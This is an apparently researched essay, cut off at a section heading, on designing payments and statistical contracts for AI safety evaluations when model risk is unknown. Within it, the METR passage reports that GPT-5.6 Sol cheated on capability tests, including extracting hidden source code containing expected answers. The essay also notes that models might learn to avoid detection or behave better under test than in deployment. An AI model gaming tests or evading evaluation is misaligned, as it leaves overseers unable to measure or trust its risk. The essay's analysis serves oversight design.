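# Paying for AI safety evaluation and incident reports when the distribution of model risk is unknown

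## The payment problem and ways to solve it without a distribution

AI safety evaluation tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A test might check, for instance, whether a model can help a novice break into a power company's network, or whether it follows its instructions when it could get around them. Incident reporting means disclosing failures that have already happened. Both cost money, and in both the payer depends on people who know more than it does. A regulator that licenses models, a foundation that funds testing or an insurer that covers developers against claims has to announce its fees, fines, premiums and rewards in advance. It usually does so without knowing how many models are dangerous, how dangerous they are, or what a proper test would cost.

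Economists call the study of such problems mechanism design. The designer usually starts with a probability distribution over levels of risk or cost, then computes the payment that does best on average. A smaller body of work, most of it from the past twenty-five years, covers what the designer can achieve without such a distribution. Economists and computer scientists wrote nearly all of it about auctions, procurement and the regulation of monopolies, and few of them had AI in mind.

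### Who gets paid, and what they can hide

A payer deals with developers, evaluators and reporters. The developer, which trains the model, knows the results of its internal tests, the incidents its staff have logged, and how much an outside evaluation would take up engineers' time and delay release. It can withhold a bad result, and it can overstate its costs to get a higher payment.

The evaluator tests the model for a fee and knows how hard it looked, but a report of no problems reads the same after two days of searching as after two months. The evaluator also depends on whatever access the developer grants, and sometimes it cannot publish freely. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, discloses such limits in its 26 June post on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to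 approve the post. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions and that both sides understood the review to cover only confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Reporters are the employees, contractors and outside researchers who notice a problem. They know what they saw, how sure they are of it and what they risk by speaking up, which may be losing a job or being sued. They can stay silent, hold a finding back until the reward rises, or present a trivial flaw as a serious one.

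This section uses four terms. A party's *type* is what it privately knows about itself. For example, if an evaluation would cost one developer $3 million and another $8 million, those costs are their types. A *prior* is a probability distribution over types that the designer takes as known before setting payments, such as "80% of developers have a cost of $3 million and 20% have a cost of $8 million". A *mechanism* is a rule, announced in advance, that sets payments, penalties or permissions based on reports and evidence. Two examples are "any developer that lets the evaluators in receives $6 million" and "each developer states its cost and receives that amount". A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting and the intended action are each party's best choice. The flat payment of $6 million is incentive compatible because a developer does best by accepting whenever its cost is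 below $6 million and refusing otherwise. Paying stated costs is not incentive compatible, because a developer with a cost of $3 million will claim $8 million.

Brooks (2026) recounts in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* that Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, added that parties may be able to walk away. What they lose by doing so depends on who is paying. A foundation can only offer money, but a regulator with licensing power can withhold a licence from a party that refuses. Some hidden matters, such as the cost of a test, are settled before anyone makes an offer, while others, such as the evaluator's effort, depend partly on the offer.

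### Why nobody has the distribution

Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) write in *Procurement without Priors* that buyers lack a reliable distribution of suppliers' costs when the product is new, when one policy has to serve very different settings, or when the technology changes quickly. A payer for AI evaluations faces at least a new product and fast-changing technology.

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, too few for a regulator to estimate the distribution of risk reliably from them. If each developer had a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, a group of five would contain no dangerous developers about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a regulator that estimated the share from that group would put it at zero. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) surveys auction rules that estimate the distribution from a sample of bidders and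 earn close to what a fully informed seller would as the number of bidders grows. It also describes rules that work with a few participants by asking them what they believe about one another. A regulator could ask developers such questions, but the answers would help only if developers had sound beliefs about the risks of their rivals' models.

The payer also cannot solve the problem by waiting for more data. Developers replace their leading models within months, so evidence about last year's models describes systems that are mostly no longer in use. Severe incidents are also rare, so a record without any is weak evidence that the risk is low. If thirty models each had an independent 9.5% chance of a severe incident, there would still be a one in twenty chance that none of them had one. This calculation also assumes that all thirty models are alike, which makes the record seem more informative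 than it is.

Measurement might make up for the lack of history if it were stable. METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this from the model's attempts at over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. The calculation broke down for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

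Under METR's standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. When METR discarded those attempts, it lost the data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the estimate became 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. If a regulator had set a higher fee for models with time horizons above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under the standard method and above it under the other two. Even the lowest estimate's confidence interval includes values on both sides of 24 hours.

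METR concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A payer therefore cannot assume that less observed misbehaviour means less risk, but it would need that assumption to turn test results into a prior.

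Expert judgement does not supply the missing distribution either. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, cite a 2023 study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of AI's extreme risks differed by a factor of about 100. The estimates are old for this field, and they concern harm to the world as a whole, whereas a payer would want the share of individual models that are unsafe. They still show that expert opinion would do little to narrow the range of possible distributions. Koh and Sanguanmoo also argue that a regulator often cannot know in advance what a laboratory will learn about its own technology, how fast it will learn it, or whether it can learn it at all.

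### The argument against rules that need fine detail

In a 1972 passage that Brooks quotes, Hurwicz observed that an organiser with a probability distribution over possible environments might maximise expected value, while one without a distribution might use some other principle, "say maximin". Maximin means choosing the rule whose worst outcome is best. Economists took up the first approach at once but, by Brooks's account, largely ignored maximin until the 2000s.

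That choice could have peculiar results. Carroll describes an auction with two bidders whose private values for an object are identical half the time and independent otherwise. The seller charges the higher bidder everything it says the object is worth. It also makes each bidder take a side bet that pays 1 if the two reported values match and costs 1 if they differ. An honest bidder breaks even on the bet, while one that lies is certain to lose it, so both tell the truth and the seller captures the object's whole value. But if the values match only 45% of the time when the seller believes 50%, an honest bidder expects to lose 0.10 on the bet and gains nothing from winning the object, so it stays away and the seller earns nothing.

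The same difficulty arises when paying for effort the payer can't observe, a case closer to AI evaluation. In the standard theory, which Carroll also reviews, the best payment for each result depends on how likely that result is under careful work compared with careless work. To pay evaluators this way, a regulator would need to know how often careful and careless teams each find nothing in a given kind of model. Both rates depend on how many of those models have something to find, which is the distribution the regulator lacks.

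The economist Robert Wilson objected to this dependence in 1987. He argued that game theory is good at working out the consequences of rules that everyone knows, but deficient where it assumes that everyone also knows each player's probability assessments. He wrote that "only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality." Many economists have since read him as demanding rules that leave out distributional detail altogether, but in this passage he called only for weaker assumptions about common knowledge.

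Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, made the concern precise by asking what a designer can achieve when the parties may hold any beliefs about one another, and any beliefs about those beliefs. A cautious designer could use only rules under which honesty is each party's best choice whatever the others know, provided the others are honest too. Bergemann and Morris showed that the designer loses nothing by this caution in certain settings, including those where there is one desired outcome for each combination of types. The designer can lose something when payments have to balance, as they would in a scheme that funded rewards for reporters entirely out of fines on developers. Rules that respond to the parties' beliefs might work better there.

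A flat payment easily meets the cautious standard. A developer offered 6 to accept an evaluation compares 6 with its own cost and needs no opinion about anyone else. The payer, however, still doesn't know whether to offer 3, 6 or 8.

### Four criteria and one payment

In an invented example, an evaluation is worth 10 to a regulator and would cost the developer an amount *c*, between 2 and 8, that only the developer knows. The regulator offers a single payment *p*, which the developer is free to refuse. If *p* is at least *c*, the evaluation takes place and the regulator keeps 10 − *p*. Otherwise the regulator gets nothing. A regulator that knew the cost would offer exactly *c* and keep 10 − *c*, the informed payoff.

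A regulator with a prior over developers' costs chooses the payment that maximises its expected payoff. If it believes that 80% of developers have cost 3 and 20% have cost 8, it should pay 3. Only the low-cost developers accept, and the expected payoff is 0.8 × (10 − 3) = 5.6. If it paid 8, every developer would accept, but the payoff would be only 2. Any amount in between pays the low-cost developers more without attracting the high-cost ones.

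Without a prior, the regulator can look for the best *worst-case guarantee*, the highest payoff it can be sure of whatever the developer's cost. A developer might refuse any fixed payment below 8, so such a payment guarantees nothing. Paying 8 guarantees a payoff of 2. This rule is *prior-free*, meaning that neither the rule nor its guarantee uses a distribution over types. But the regulator still relies on costs lying between 2 and 8, and a developer with a cost of 8.1 would reduce the guarantee to zero. Rewards that depend on e-values, measures of test evidence whose average is at most 1 whenever a model fails the safety requirement, are also prior-free.

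*Regret* is the informed payoff minus the payoff obtained. With a fixed payment *p* below 8, the regulator may overpay a developer whose cost is 2, which wastes *p* − 2, or offer too little to a developer whose cost is just above *p*, which forgoes almost 10 − *p*. Raising the payment increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two are equal at *p* = 6, where regret is never more than 4.

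A random payment does better. Suppose the regulator draws the payment *t* from a distribution with density 1/(10 − *t*), running from 2 up to a ceiling *b*. The density must integrate to 1, so ln(8/(10 − *b*)) = 1, which gives *b* = 10 − 8/e, or about 7.06. A developer with cost *c* accepts any draw above *c*. At each of those draws the regulator keeps 10 − *t*, which cancels against the density, so its expected payoff is *b* − *c*. The informed payoff is 10 − *c*, so regret is 10 − *b* = 8/e ≈ 2.94 for every cost up to 7.06. Developers with higher costs never accept, but the regulator could have gained less than 2.94 from them.

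No rule can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2.94. The proof adapts one in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) for a seller setting a price. Here, the price becomes what the regulator keeps, and the buyer's value becomes 10 minus the developer's cost. The proof uses a population of developers in which the share with cost *t* or less is 2.94/(10 − *t*). About 37% of them have cost exactly 2, and the rest have costs spread up to 7.06. Any payment *t* from 2 to 7.06 earns the regulator (10 − *t*) × 2.94/(10 − *t*) = 2.94 on average, and no payment outside that range earns more. A regulator who knew each developer's cost would average 5.89. Every rule therefore falls short by at least 2.94 on average, so it must fall short by at least that much with some developer in the population.

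The remaining criterion is the best guaranteed *share* of the informed payoff, which computer scientists call the competitive ratio. The best fixed payment is again 8, because anything lower might earn a share of zero. In the worst case, the developer's cost is 2 and the regulator keeps 2 out of a possible 8, or 25%. Randomising the payment also raises this guarantee. *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023) shows that the best guaranteed share is 1/(1 + ln(*h*/*l*)) when the possible gains run from *l* to *h*. Here they run from 2 to 8, so the share is 1/(1 + ln 4), about 42%. To achieve it, the regulator pays 8 with probability 0.42 and otherwise draws a payment *t* between 2 and 8, with density 0.42/(10 − *t*). Its expected payoff is then 42% of the informed payoff at every cost.

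| Rule | Expected payoff under the 80/20 belief | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | Lowest share of informed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 3 (best under the prior) | 5.6 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Pay 8 (best worst case) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Pay 6 (smallest regret, fixed) | 3.2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Random, 2 to 7.06 (smallest regret) | 3.25 | 0 | 2.94 | 0 |
| Random, 2 to 8 (best share) | 2.51 | 0.84 | 4.65 | 42% |

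The figures for random payments are averages over the draw. In a single case the regulator may draw a payment of 2.1, meet a developer whose cost is 2.2, and lose an evaluation that would have left the regulator 7.8 better off. The lottery also works only if a refusal is final, because a developer that could come back next quarter for another draw would keep refusing until it got a high one. Random prices are a hedge against not knowing the distribution. Carroll points out that a seller who knows it never needs to randomise, since one fixed price is always optimal. A public agency would also probably struggle to explain to two similar companies why one of them got 7 and the other 3.

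### Choosing among the criteria

Hartline explains that the criteria disagree because they guard against different losses. A worst-case rule is designed for the case where there is little to gain, here the developer with cost 8. A regret rule is designed for the case where there is most to lose, here the developer with cost 2, and gives no protection at the high-cost end. A rule that guarantees a share gives equal protection at every cost level.

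This matters more for AI than for a seller of goods, because every evaluation in the example is worth 10, whoever the developer is. If the models that cost most to test are also the most dangerous, a regulator that minimises regret on these figures leaves the most dangerous models untested. To fix this, the regulator has to include the higher value of those evaluations in the payoff and solve the problem again, since choosing a different criterion would not help. The closest formal treatment Carroll mentions is Auster's model of a seller whose own cost depends on the buyer's private type.

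A guaranteed share also has a weakness, because a ratio depends on where zero is set. Hartline defends ratios when zero is a natural status quo, such as no sale. For a regulator, the status quo is an untested model in use, which may do harm. If the regulator counts that harm as a starting loss, rather than as part of the 10 that an evaluation is worth, its payoff can be negative and "42% of the informed payoff" no longer means anything useful. Regret is unaffected because it is the difference between two payoffs that both include the same loss.

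Bergemann and colleagues describe a framework, due to Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, that connects the prior-free criteria. In it, the designer maximises the lowest value of its own payoff minus λ times the informed payoff. Setting λ to 0 gives the worst-case rule, and setting it to 1 gives the regret rule. The best guaranteed share, 0.42 in the example, is the largest λ for which the designer can keep that difference from ever falling below zero.

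A designer with partial knowledge of the distribution can use an *ambiguity set*, the collection of distributions it regards as possible. *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing* (2025), for example, considers every distribution of buyers' valuations that fits a known mean, variance and maximum. Suppose the regulator trusts only one feature of its 80/20 belief, the average cost of 4. For a payment *p* above 4, the least favourable population has some developers at cost 2 and the others just above *p*. The share that accepts is then at least (*p* − 4)/(*p* − 2), and the guaranteed payoff is (10 − *p*)(*p* − 4)/(*p* − 2). This payoff peaks at 2, when *p* = 6. Paying 8 already guaranteed 2, so knowing the average does not improve the guarantee from a fixed payment. If the average were 3, the regulator could pay about 4.83 and be sure of 3.34 in expectation. The usefulness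 of a statistic therefore depends on the number itself as well as its accuracy, and the payer does not know that number until it has collected the statistic.

A payer can also use a prior it does not fully trust. Pavan's *Robust Contract Design* considers a designer that has a model of the world but needs approval from a supervisor that distrusts the model. The supervisor insists on some fraction of the best possible guarantee, and the designer uses its model to choose among the rules that meet this requirement. Suppose the regulator holds the 80/20 belief and its supervisor demands a guarantee of 1, half of the maximum. The regulator can pay 8 with probability one half and 3 otherwise. Its lowest expected payoff is then exactly 1, and it expects 3.8 under its own belief. It would expect 5.6 with no supervisor and 2 with a supervisor that insisted on the full guarantee.

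All of this concerns a single evaluation that either happens or does not. Guarantees are weak in this case because a refusal leaves the payer with nothing. If the highest possible cost rises from 8 to 9.99, the best guaranteed share drops from 42% to 13%. Bergemann and colleagues show that much stronger guarantees are possible when the supplier can choose how much to provide. The buyer in their model knows its own value for each quantity but nothing about costs, and it pays a constant fraction of that value.

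To apply this to testing, suppose that *q* hours are worth 2√*q* to the regulator, so each extra hour is worth less than the one before, and that each hour costs the developer the same unknown amount *k*. The regulator pays half of the value, √*q*. The developer picks the hours that maximise √*q* − *kq*, which gives √*q* = 1/(2*k*), and the regulator keeps the other half of the value, 1/(2*k*). If the regulator had known *k*, the largest possible total gain would have been 1/*k*. The regulator therefore gets 50% of that gain whatever *k* is, and no other payment rule guarantees more. If each further hour may cost the developer more than the last, in some unknown way, the best rule is to pay about 41% of the value, which guarantees the regulator about 41% of the possible gain.

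The guarantee improves on the all-or-nothing case because a developer with high costs does fewer hours of testing instead of refusing. But the regulator has to know how the value of testing grows with the amount of it. Bergemann and colleagues think a procurement officer can learn this from how the organisation responds to prices. Buyers of AI evaluations have very few past purchases to consult, whereas buyers of cement have decades of them. The value of an extra hour of testing also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

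## Rewards for developers tied to test evidence

A regulator can know how often a dangerous model could pass a given test without knowing how many models are dangerous. If the requirement is a failure rate below 1%, a model that violates it fails at least once in a hundred attempts on average, which limits its chance of getting through several hundred attempts without a failure. Statisticians, writing mostly about drug companies, have combined such limits with the cost of the test and the value of approval to design rewards that only developers with compliant products expect to profit from.

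In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) describe a company that can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. An ineffective drug passes the trial 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug does not work expects to collect only $5 million, so it does not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to collect $50 million, so it does. With twenty ineffective drugs for each effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the trial is just as accurate. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) concludes that ordinary hypothesis testing is not incentive compatible, since people who know they have a placebo may still gain by testing it.

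### The statistical contract

Bates and colleagues propose a *statistical contract*, in which a party pays to be tested and receives a licence whose size depends on the test data. For an AI developer, it would work as follows.

1. The regulator publishes a menu of licence functions. Each function *f* states, for every possible test result, the most that the developer may earn from the model.
2. The developer picks one function from the menu, or declines the contract.
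3. It pays a cost *C* to have the model tested.
4. The test produces data *Z*, whose distribution depends on how safe the model is.
5. The developer receives a licence to earn up to *f*(*Z*).

The developer must choose its function before it sees the data, and it never gets *C* back. Ordinary approval is the special case where the menu has only one function, which pays the full value of the market after a pass and nothing after a fail.

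A developer that can use its whole licence expects a profit of E[*f*(*Z*)] − *C*, where E stands for the average over test results. The regulator wants every *failing developer*, one whose model does not meet the safety requirement, to decline. (Statistical papers call it a null agent.) A failing developer declines if no function on the menu offers it a positive expected profit, so the regulator needs

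E[*f*(*Z*)] ≤ *C*, for every failing model and every *f* on the menu.

This assumes that a developer which expects only to break even stays out. Dividing both sides by *C* gives E[*f*(*Z*)/*C*] ≤ 1. A licence cannot be negative, so *f*(*Z*)/*C* is non-negative and averages at most 1 when the model fails the requirement, which is the definition of an e-value. A licence function therefore meets the condition exactly when it is *C* times an e-value. The condition does not depend on the share of developers whose models fail. A developer that pays $2 million and obtains an e-value of 30 may earn up to $60 million. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) notes that a failing model reaches an e-value of 30 or more at most one time in 30.

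The economist Aleksey Tetenov had already worked out the pass-or-fail version in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016). He shows that a regulator can screen out every undesirable applicant by setting the test's error rate, the chance that a bad product passes, to the cost of the trial divided by the benefit of approval. For an average late-stage drug trial, that is about 15%. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) gives the underlying figures, a trial cost of $119.2 million and a benefit of $802 million. Drugs in the top tenth by sales bring in 5.5 times the average, which lowers the rate to 2.7%.

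### An unsafe model and 528 trials

Suppose, with invented figures, that testing an AI model costs $2 million and permission to deploy it is worth $400 million. In each trial, the tester asks the model for help with a cyberattack, and the model fails if it complies. Its failure rate must be below 1%. Under Tetenov's rule, an unsafe model may pass the test at most 2/400, or 0.5%, of the time.

The simplest test requires *n* trials without a failure. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes with probability 0.99ⁿ, and a worse model passes less often. The smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.005 is 528. With 528 trials, an unsafe developer expects to receive about $1.98 million, slightly less than the $2 million cost, while a developer whose model fails once in 10,000 trials passes about 95% of the time and expects to gain about $377 million. The e-value is 200 for a run without failures,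 because the $400 million reward is 200 times the cost, and 0 for any other result.

At the conventional error rate of 5%, 299 clean trials would be enough. An unsafe developer would expect to collect $19.8 million and gain about $18 million. The number of trials has to rise with the value of the market, although slowly:

| Value of approval (cost fixed at $2 million) | Highest pass rate for an unsafe model | Clean trials needed | Pass rate if the model fails 1 in 200 | Pass rate if it fails 1 in 10,000 |
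|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 230 | 32% | 98% |
| $400 million | 0.5% | 528 | 7% | 95% |
| $40 billion | 0.005% | 986 | 0.7% | 91% |

A model that fails once in 200 trials meets the requirement but usually fails the test. Its developer would still enter if passing were worth $400 million, because a 7% chance of passing would be worth about $28 million.

The standard in the table depends on how much approval is worth to the developer, not on how much harm the model could do. A model with a small market faces 230 trials instead of 986, even if it could do just as much harm. This doesn't matter if failing developers always stay out, but if one enters by mistake, its model has up to a 10% chance of passing.

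### Why a cautious regulator must meet the condition

Bates and colleagues prove that a menu is maximin optimal over all populations of developers if and only if E[*f*(*Z*)] ≤ *C* for failing developers. They assume that the regulator gains a limited amount from licensing a compliant model, loses from licensing a failing one, and gets zero when a developer declines.

No menu can guarantee the regulator a payoff above zero, because every developer in the population might be a failing one, and the regulator gains nothing from those. A menu that meets the condition guarantees at least zero, because it keeps out all failing developers and the regulator never loses from the compliant ones who enter.

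A menu that breaks the condition contains at least one licence from which some failing developer expects more than *C*. That developer enters and sometimes wins a licence, and the regulator loses, say, 1 on average. Each compliant developer brings in at most, say, 10. The regulator gains while compliant developers are common, but its expected payoff is negative once failing developers make up more than ten in every eleven. As their share approaches 1, the payoff approaches −1, so the guarantee is below zero.

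It is more reasonable to fear that almost all developers will be failing ones when bad products are cheap to produce. Tetenov thinks the supply of bad proposals is close to unlimited in many fields, and in drug development an estimated 30,000 candidates are abandoned for each one that reaches late-stage trials. This worst case looks less plausible for the most capable AI models, because so few companies train them. It would look more plausible if modified versions of existing models also needed a licence, since many people can make such versions.

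Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, adds that a regulator can't easily check a prior about product quality, because the relevant population is everyone who might apply, and anyone deterred from applying never appears in the records. In his model, a regulator that does hold a prior would always choose a somewhat looser test than one whose error rate is the applicant's cost *C* divided by its benefit from approval, accepting a few bad products to approve more good ones. As the regulator assigns more and more probability to bad products, its best test converges to the one with that error rate.

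### Choosing among the menus that qualify

A weakness of the theorem is that a regulator can also meet its condition by offering nothing, or by charging $2 million for a licence never worth more than $1 million. Nobody enters in either case, so the payoff is zero, which is the best possible guarantee. Tetenov makes the same point about a rule that rejects every application. He discards that rule because the test at the deterrent level does as well with bad products and better with good ones.

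In a second theorem, Bates and colleagues show that the largest qualifying menu, which contains all e-values multiplied by *C*, does at least as well for the regulator as any smaller one if the regulator's benefit from a compliant model is linear in the size of the licence. Linear means that each further dollar of permitted earnings adds the same benefit. Failing developers stay out whichever qualifying menu the regulator offers. A compliant developer with more functions to choose from can always find one with an expected licence at least as large as before, and under linearity the regulator gains whenever that developer does. The result holds for every distribution of developers, so it is much stronger than the worst-case theorem.

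The full menu is infinite, but the regulator doesn't have to write it down. The developer proposes a licence function, and the regulator checks that its expected value is at most *C* for every failing model.

Linearity seems plausible for a drug whose sales grow with the number of patients it helps. But suppose the public gets almost all the benefit of an AI model from the first $100 million of sales. A $100 million licence can have an error rate of 2%, which requires 390 clean trials, and a model that fails once in 200 trials passes all 390 with a probability of 14%. If the menu also includes a $400 million licence that the model has a 7% chance of earning, the developer prefers that one. The regulator prefers the 14% chance that the model reaches the market, so it does better by removing the larger licence. Bates and colleagues still show that, without linearity, the full menu attracts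 the largest number of compliant developers and gives them the largest expected licences. They regard this as a reasonable proxy for public benefit.

### Why developers choose a pass-or-fail test

Suppose a developer can choose any e-value, and let *R* be the most it could earn from approval. It should choose the e-value that gives its own model the largest expected licence, subject to the rule that the expected licence for a failing model is at most *C*.

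This works like spending a budget. Promising a licence after a particular test result uses up the budget in proportion to how likely a failing model is to produce that result, and benefits the developer in proportion to how likely its own model is to do so. The second probability divided by the first is the *likelihood ratio*. The developer gets the most for its budget by promising itself the full *R* after the results with the highest ratios, in descending order until the budget runs out, and nothing after any other result. A failing model then passes with probability *C*/*R*. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, this test has the highest chance of passing a good product for a given error rate.

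In the AI example, a clean run has the highest likelihood ratio, and the developer chooses a licence that has value only if the run is clean. It could have chosen a graded licence, whose value starts at $2 million and is multiplied by 1.01 after each clean trial and by 0.01 after each failure. This is also a valid e-value, since 0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. After 528 trials, the graded licence would be worth about $383 million with no failures and $3.8 million with one. A developer whose model fails once in 10,000 trials expects $363 million from it, compared with $379 million from the pass-or-fail test, but might still prefer the graded licence if it dislikes risk.

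The same developer could also ask for a longer test. With 740 trials and one failure allowed, an unsafe model's chance of passing stays just under 0.5%, while the chance for the developer's own model rises from 95% to 99.7%. The increase is worth about $19 million to the developer, probably far more than the 212 extra trials would cost. Bates and colleagues expect such choices to be typical, because e-values tend to grow exponentially with the amount of data. A developer with a good model would buy enough testing to earn the maximum almost every time.

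The regulator does not have to know *R* or how safe the developer believes its model is. Each developer chooses the right test for its own circumstances, because any other test would lower its expected licence. The proof covers a single failing type, here a model with a failure rate of exactly 1%. It extends to the example because models with higher failure rates do worse on the same test.

### Drug approval and looser standards

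Bates and colleagues used the condition to check three simplified versions of how the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The *standard* protocol requires two successful trials, each with a 2.5% chance of passing a placebo. The *modernized* protocol requires one successful trial with a stricter threshold. The *accelerated* protocol requires at least one success in two trials. The figures below are what a company would expect to gain by testing a drug it knew to be a placebo, if the trials cost $50 million.

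| Protocol | Chance that a placebo is approved | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Modernized | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Accelerated | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The standard protocol deters bluffing except with the most profitable drugs. When the evidence required is weaker, deterrence fails at lower profits, and under the accelerated protocol it has failed by the time profits reach $10 billion. That protocol is looser than the agency's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. Some economists have called for significance thresholds as high as 30% for certain diseases, after weighing the harm from bad approvals against the harm from missed cures.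 Bates and colleagues object that this calculation treats the set of drugs that companies submit as fixed, when a looser threshold would lead them to submit worse ones.

The table probably overstates the temptation to bluff. It leaves out lawsuits, reputational damage, insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, and penalties for testing a known placebo. It also assumes trials cost little, because a bluffer would choose small, cheap ones. The pattern across the rows does not depend on these details. It matters for AI because a regulator under pressure to speed up approvals would face the same trade-off.

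### What has to hold for AI models

The contract needs a testable requirement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major framework for AI regulation states acceptable risk as a number. It proposes that an authority set a maximum failure probability and that developers have to show they meet it, using an automatic braking system as its example. For the gravest dangers, a tolerable failure rate would be far below 1%. With a limit of one failure in a million and the same costs, the test would need about 5.3 million trials without a failure.

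A list of requirements causes a further problem. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies statistical contracts to AI providers, with an entry fee *C*, licences capped at *R* and tests at level *C*/*R*. In their model, a regulator can keep out every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only if the set of non-compliant patterns of evidence is closed and convex. Roughly, this means that mixing two non-compliant models never produces a compliant one.

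Suppose the limit on harmful answers is 1% for hacking requests and 1% for biology requests. One model gives harmful answers to 1.6% of hacking requests and to no biology requests, and another does the reverse. A developer that sends each request to one of the two at random has a rate of 0.8% on both and meets both limits. When the licence depends on a single draw of evidence, its expected value for this mixture is the average of its expected values for the two models. If that value is at most *C* for each model, it is also at most *C* for the mixture and for an honest developer whose single model has rates of 0.8%.

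Longer tests lead to much the same result. If a developer must pass 528 clean trials of each kind, a compliant developer with failure rates of 0.8% passes about 0.02% of the time, so it stays out. One that fails once in 10,000 trials of each kind still passes 90% of the time. A checklist therefore keeps out borderline applicants, which may be acceptable to a regulator. Singh and colleagues tested a contract of this kind on image classifiers, which are much simpler than a general-purpose AI model. They found that a developer with a compliant model could reach the cap of 250, while one with a non-compliant model could not recover its fee of 15.

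The developer also has to know its own risk. METR could not robustly measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and a developer may not know much more about a new model than its evaluators. A developer might believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and that otherwise the rate is 1%. With 528 trials, the model would have about a 0.59% chance of passing. The developer would enter because it would expect to collect $2.36 million for its $2 million. Of the models from such developers that passed, 84% would be unsafe.

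Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* how much stricter the test must be to cover this case. A developer enters only if it expects to pass with probability at least *C*/*R*. If the test's error rate is τ, the chance that a developer's model is unsafe and passes is at most τ. The unsafe share of passing models is therefore no more than τ*R*/*C*. To keep it below 25%, the regulator sets τ to a quarter of *C*/*R*, which takes 666 clean trials in the AI example. The developer with one chance in a thousand would then expect to collect under $900,000, so it stays out. The regulator still needs no prior, because paying to enter reveals something about what the developer believes.

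The bound still holds when developers' beliefs are wrong, as long as developers as a group would not lose money on testing on average, given how safe their models really are. Drug companies that stay in business probably meet this condition, but an AI company whose investors will pay for growth might accept losses on testing for years. Tetenov also gives an example in which approval is worth 10 to a developer if its product is good, 1 if it is neutral and nothing if it is bad. A developer that thinks its product is 90% likely to be bad still gains by testing it, and the regulator loses on average. AI developers that expect an outsized reward for the best model could be in a similar position.

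The trials have to resemble deployment and be independent of one another. If the 528 requests were 44 requests in twelve wordings each, and an unsafe model treated all wordings of a request alike, it would pass about 64% of the time and its developer would expect to gain $255 million. A model may also behave better in tests than in deployment. Ramdas assumes that the payer can verify the experiment, and says that deliberate manipulation of the data is arguably impossible to handle.

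Developers must bear the full cost of the test at every attempt. Tetenov points out that, under this condition, repeating an unprofitable test does not make it profitable. But much of the cost of an AI evaluation may go into building it. If each repeat run cost only $10,000, it would offer an unsafe developer an expected gain of nearly $2 million, so the regulator would have to charge a fee to make up the difference. Submitting many versions at once has a similar effect. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that the standard should tighten as more claims are tested if the cost of research is fixed, but need not if the cost rises in proportion to the number of claims. A developer that could submit ten versions for a single $2 million, and deploy whichever passed, should face an error rate of 0.05% on each, or 757 clean trials per version. *Principal-agent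 hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the contract to experiments that change as results come in.

The regulator could also charge a higher fee and require fewer trials. If entry cost $20 million instead of $2 million, 299 trials would be enough to deter unsafe developers. A developer whose model fails once in 200 trials would be better off, because its chance of passing would rise from 7% to 22%. One whose model fails once in 10,000 would be about $9 million worse off, and a small company might be unable to pay the fee.

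Finally, the regulator has to know the value of approval, *R*, or be able to cap it. The full menu works with an unknown *R* only because the licence limits what the developer may earn. The Food and Drug Administration does not cap drug profits. An AI regulator would have to track a developer's revenue and stop it from earning more than the limit, which it could hardly do after the developer had published its model for anyone to copy. It would also struggle to value a model that the developer uses in its own research and never sells. Without a cap, the regulator has to guess *R*. If it sets 528 trials for a model that turns out to be worth $40 billion, an unsafe developer expects to gain about $196 million. If it guesses $40 billion for a model worth $400 million, the pass rate of a very safe model falls from 95% to 91%, and the pass rate of one that fails once in 200 trials falls from 7%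 to 0.7%.

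## Repeated tests, stated risk levels and cautious developers

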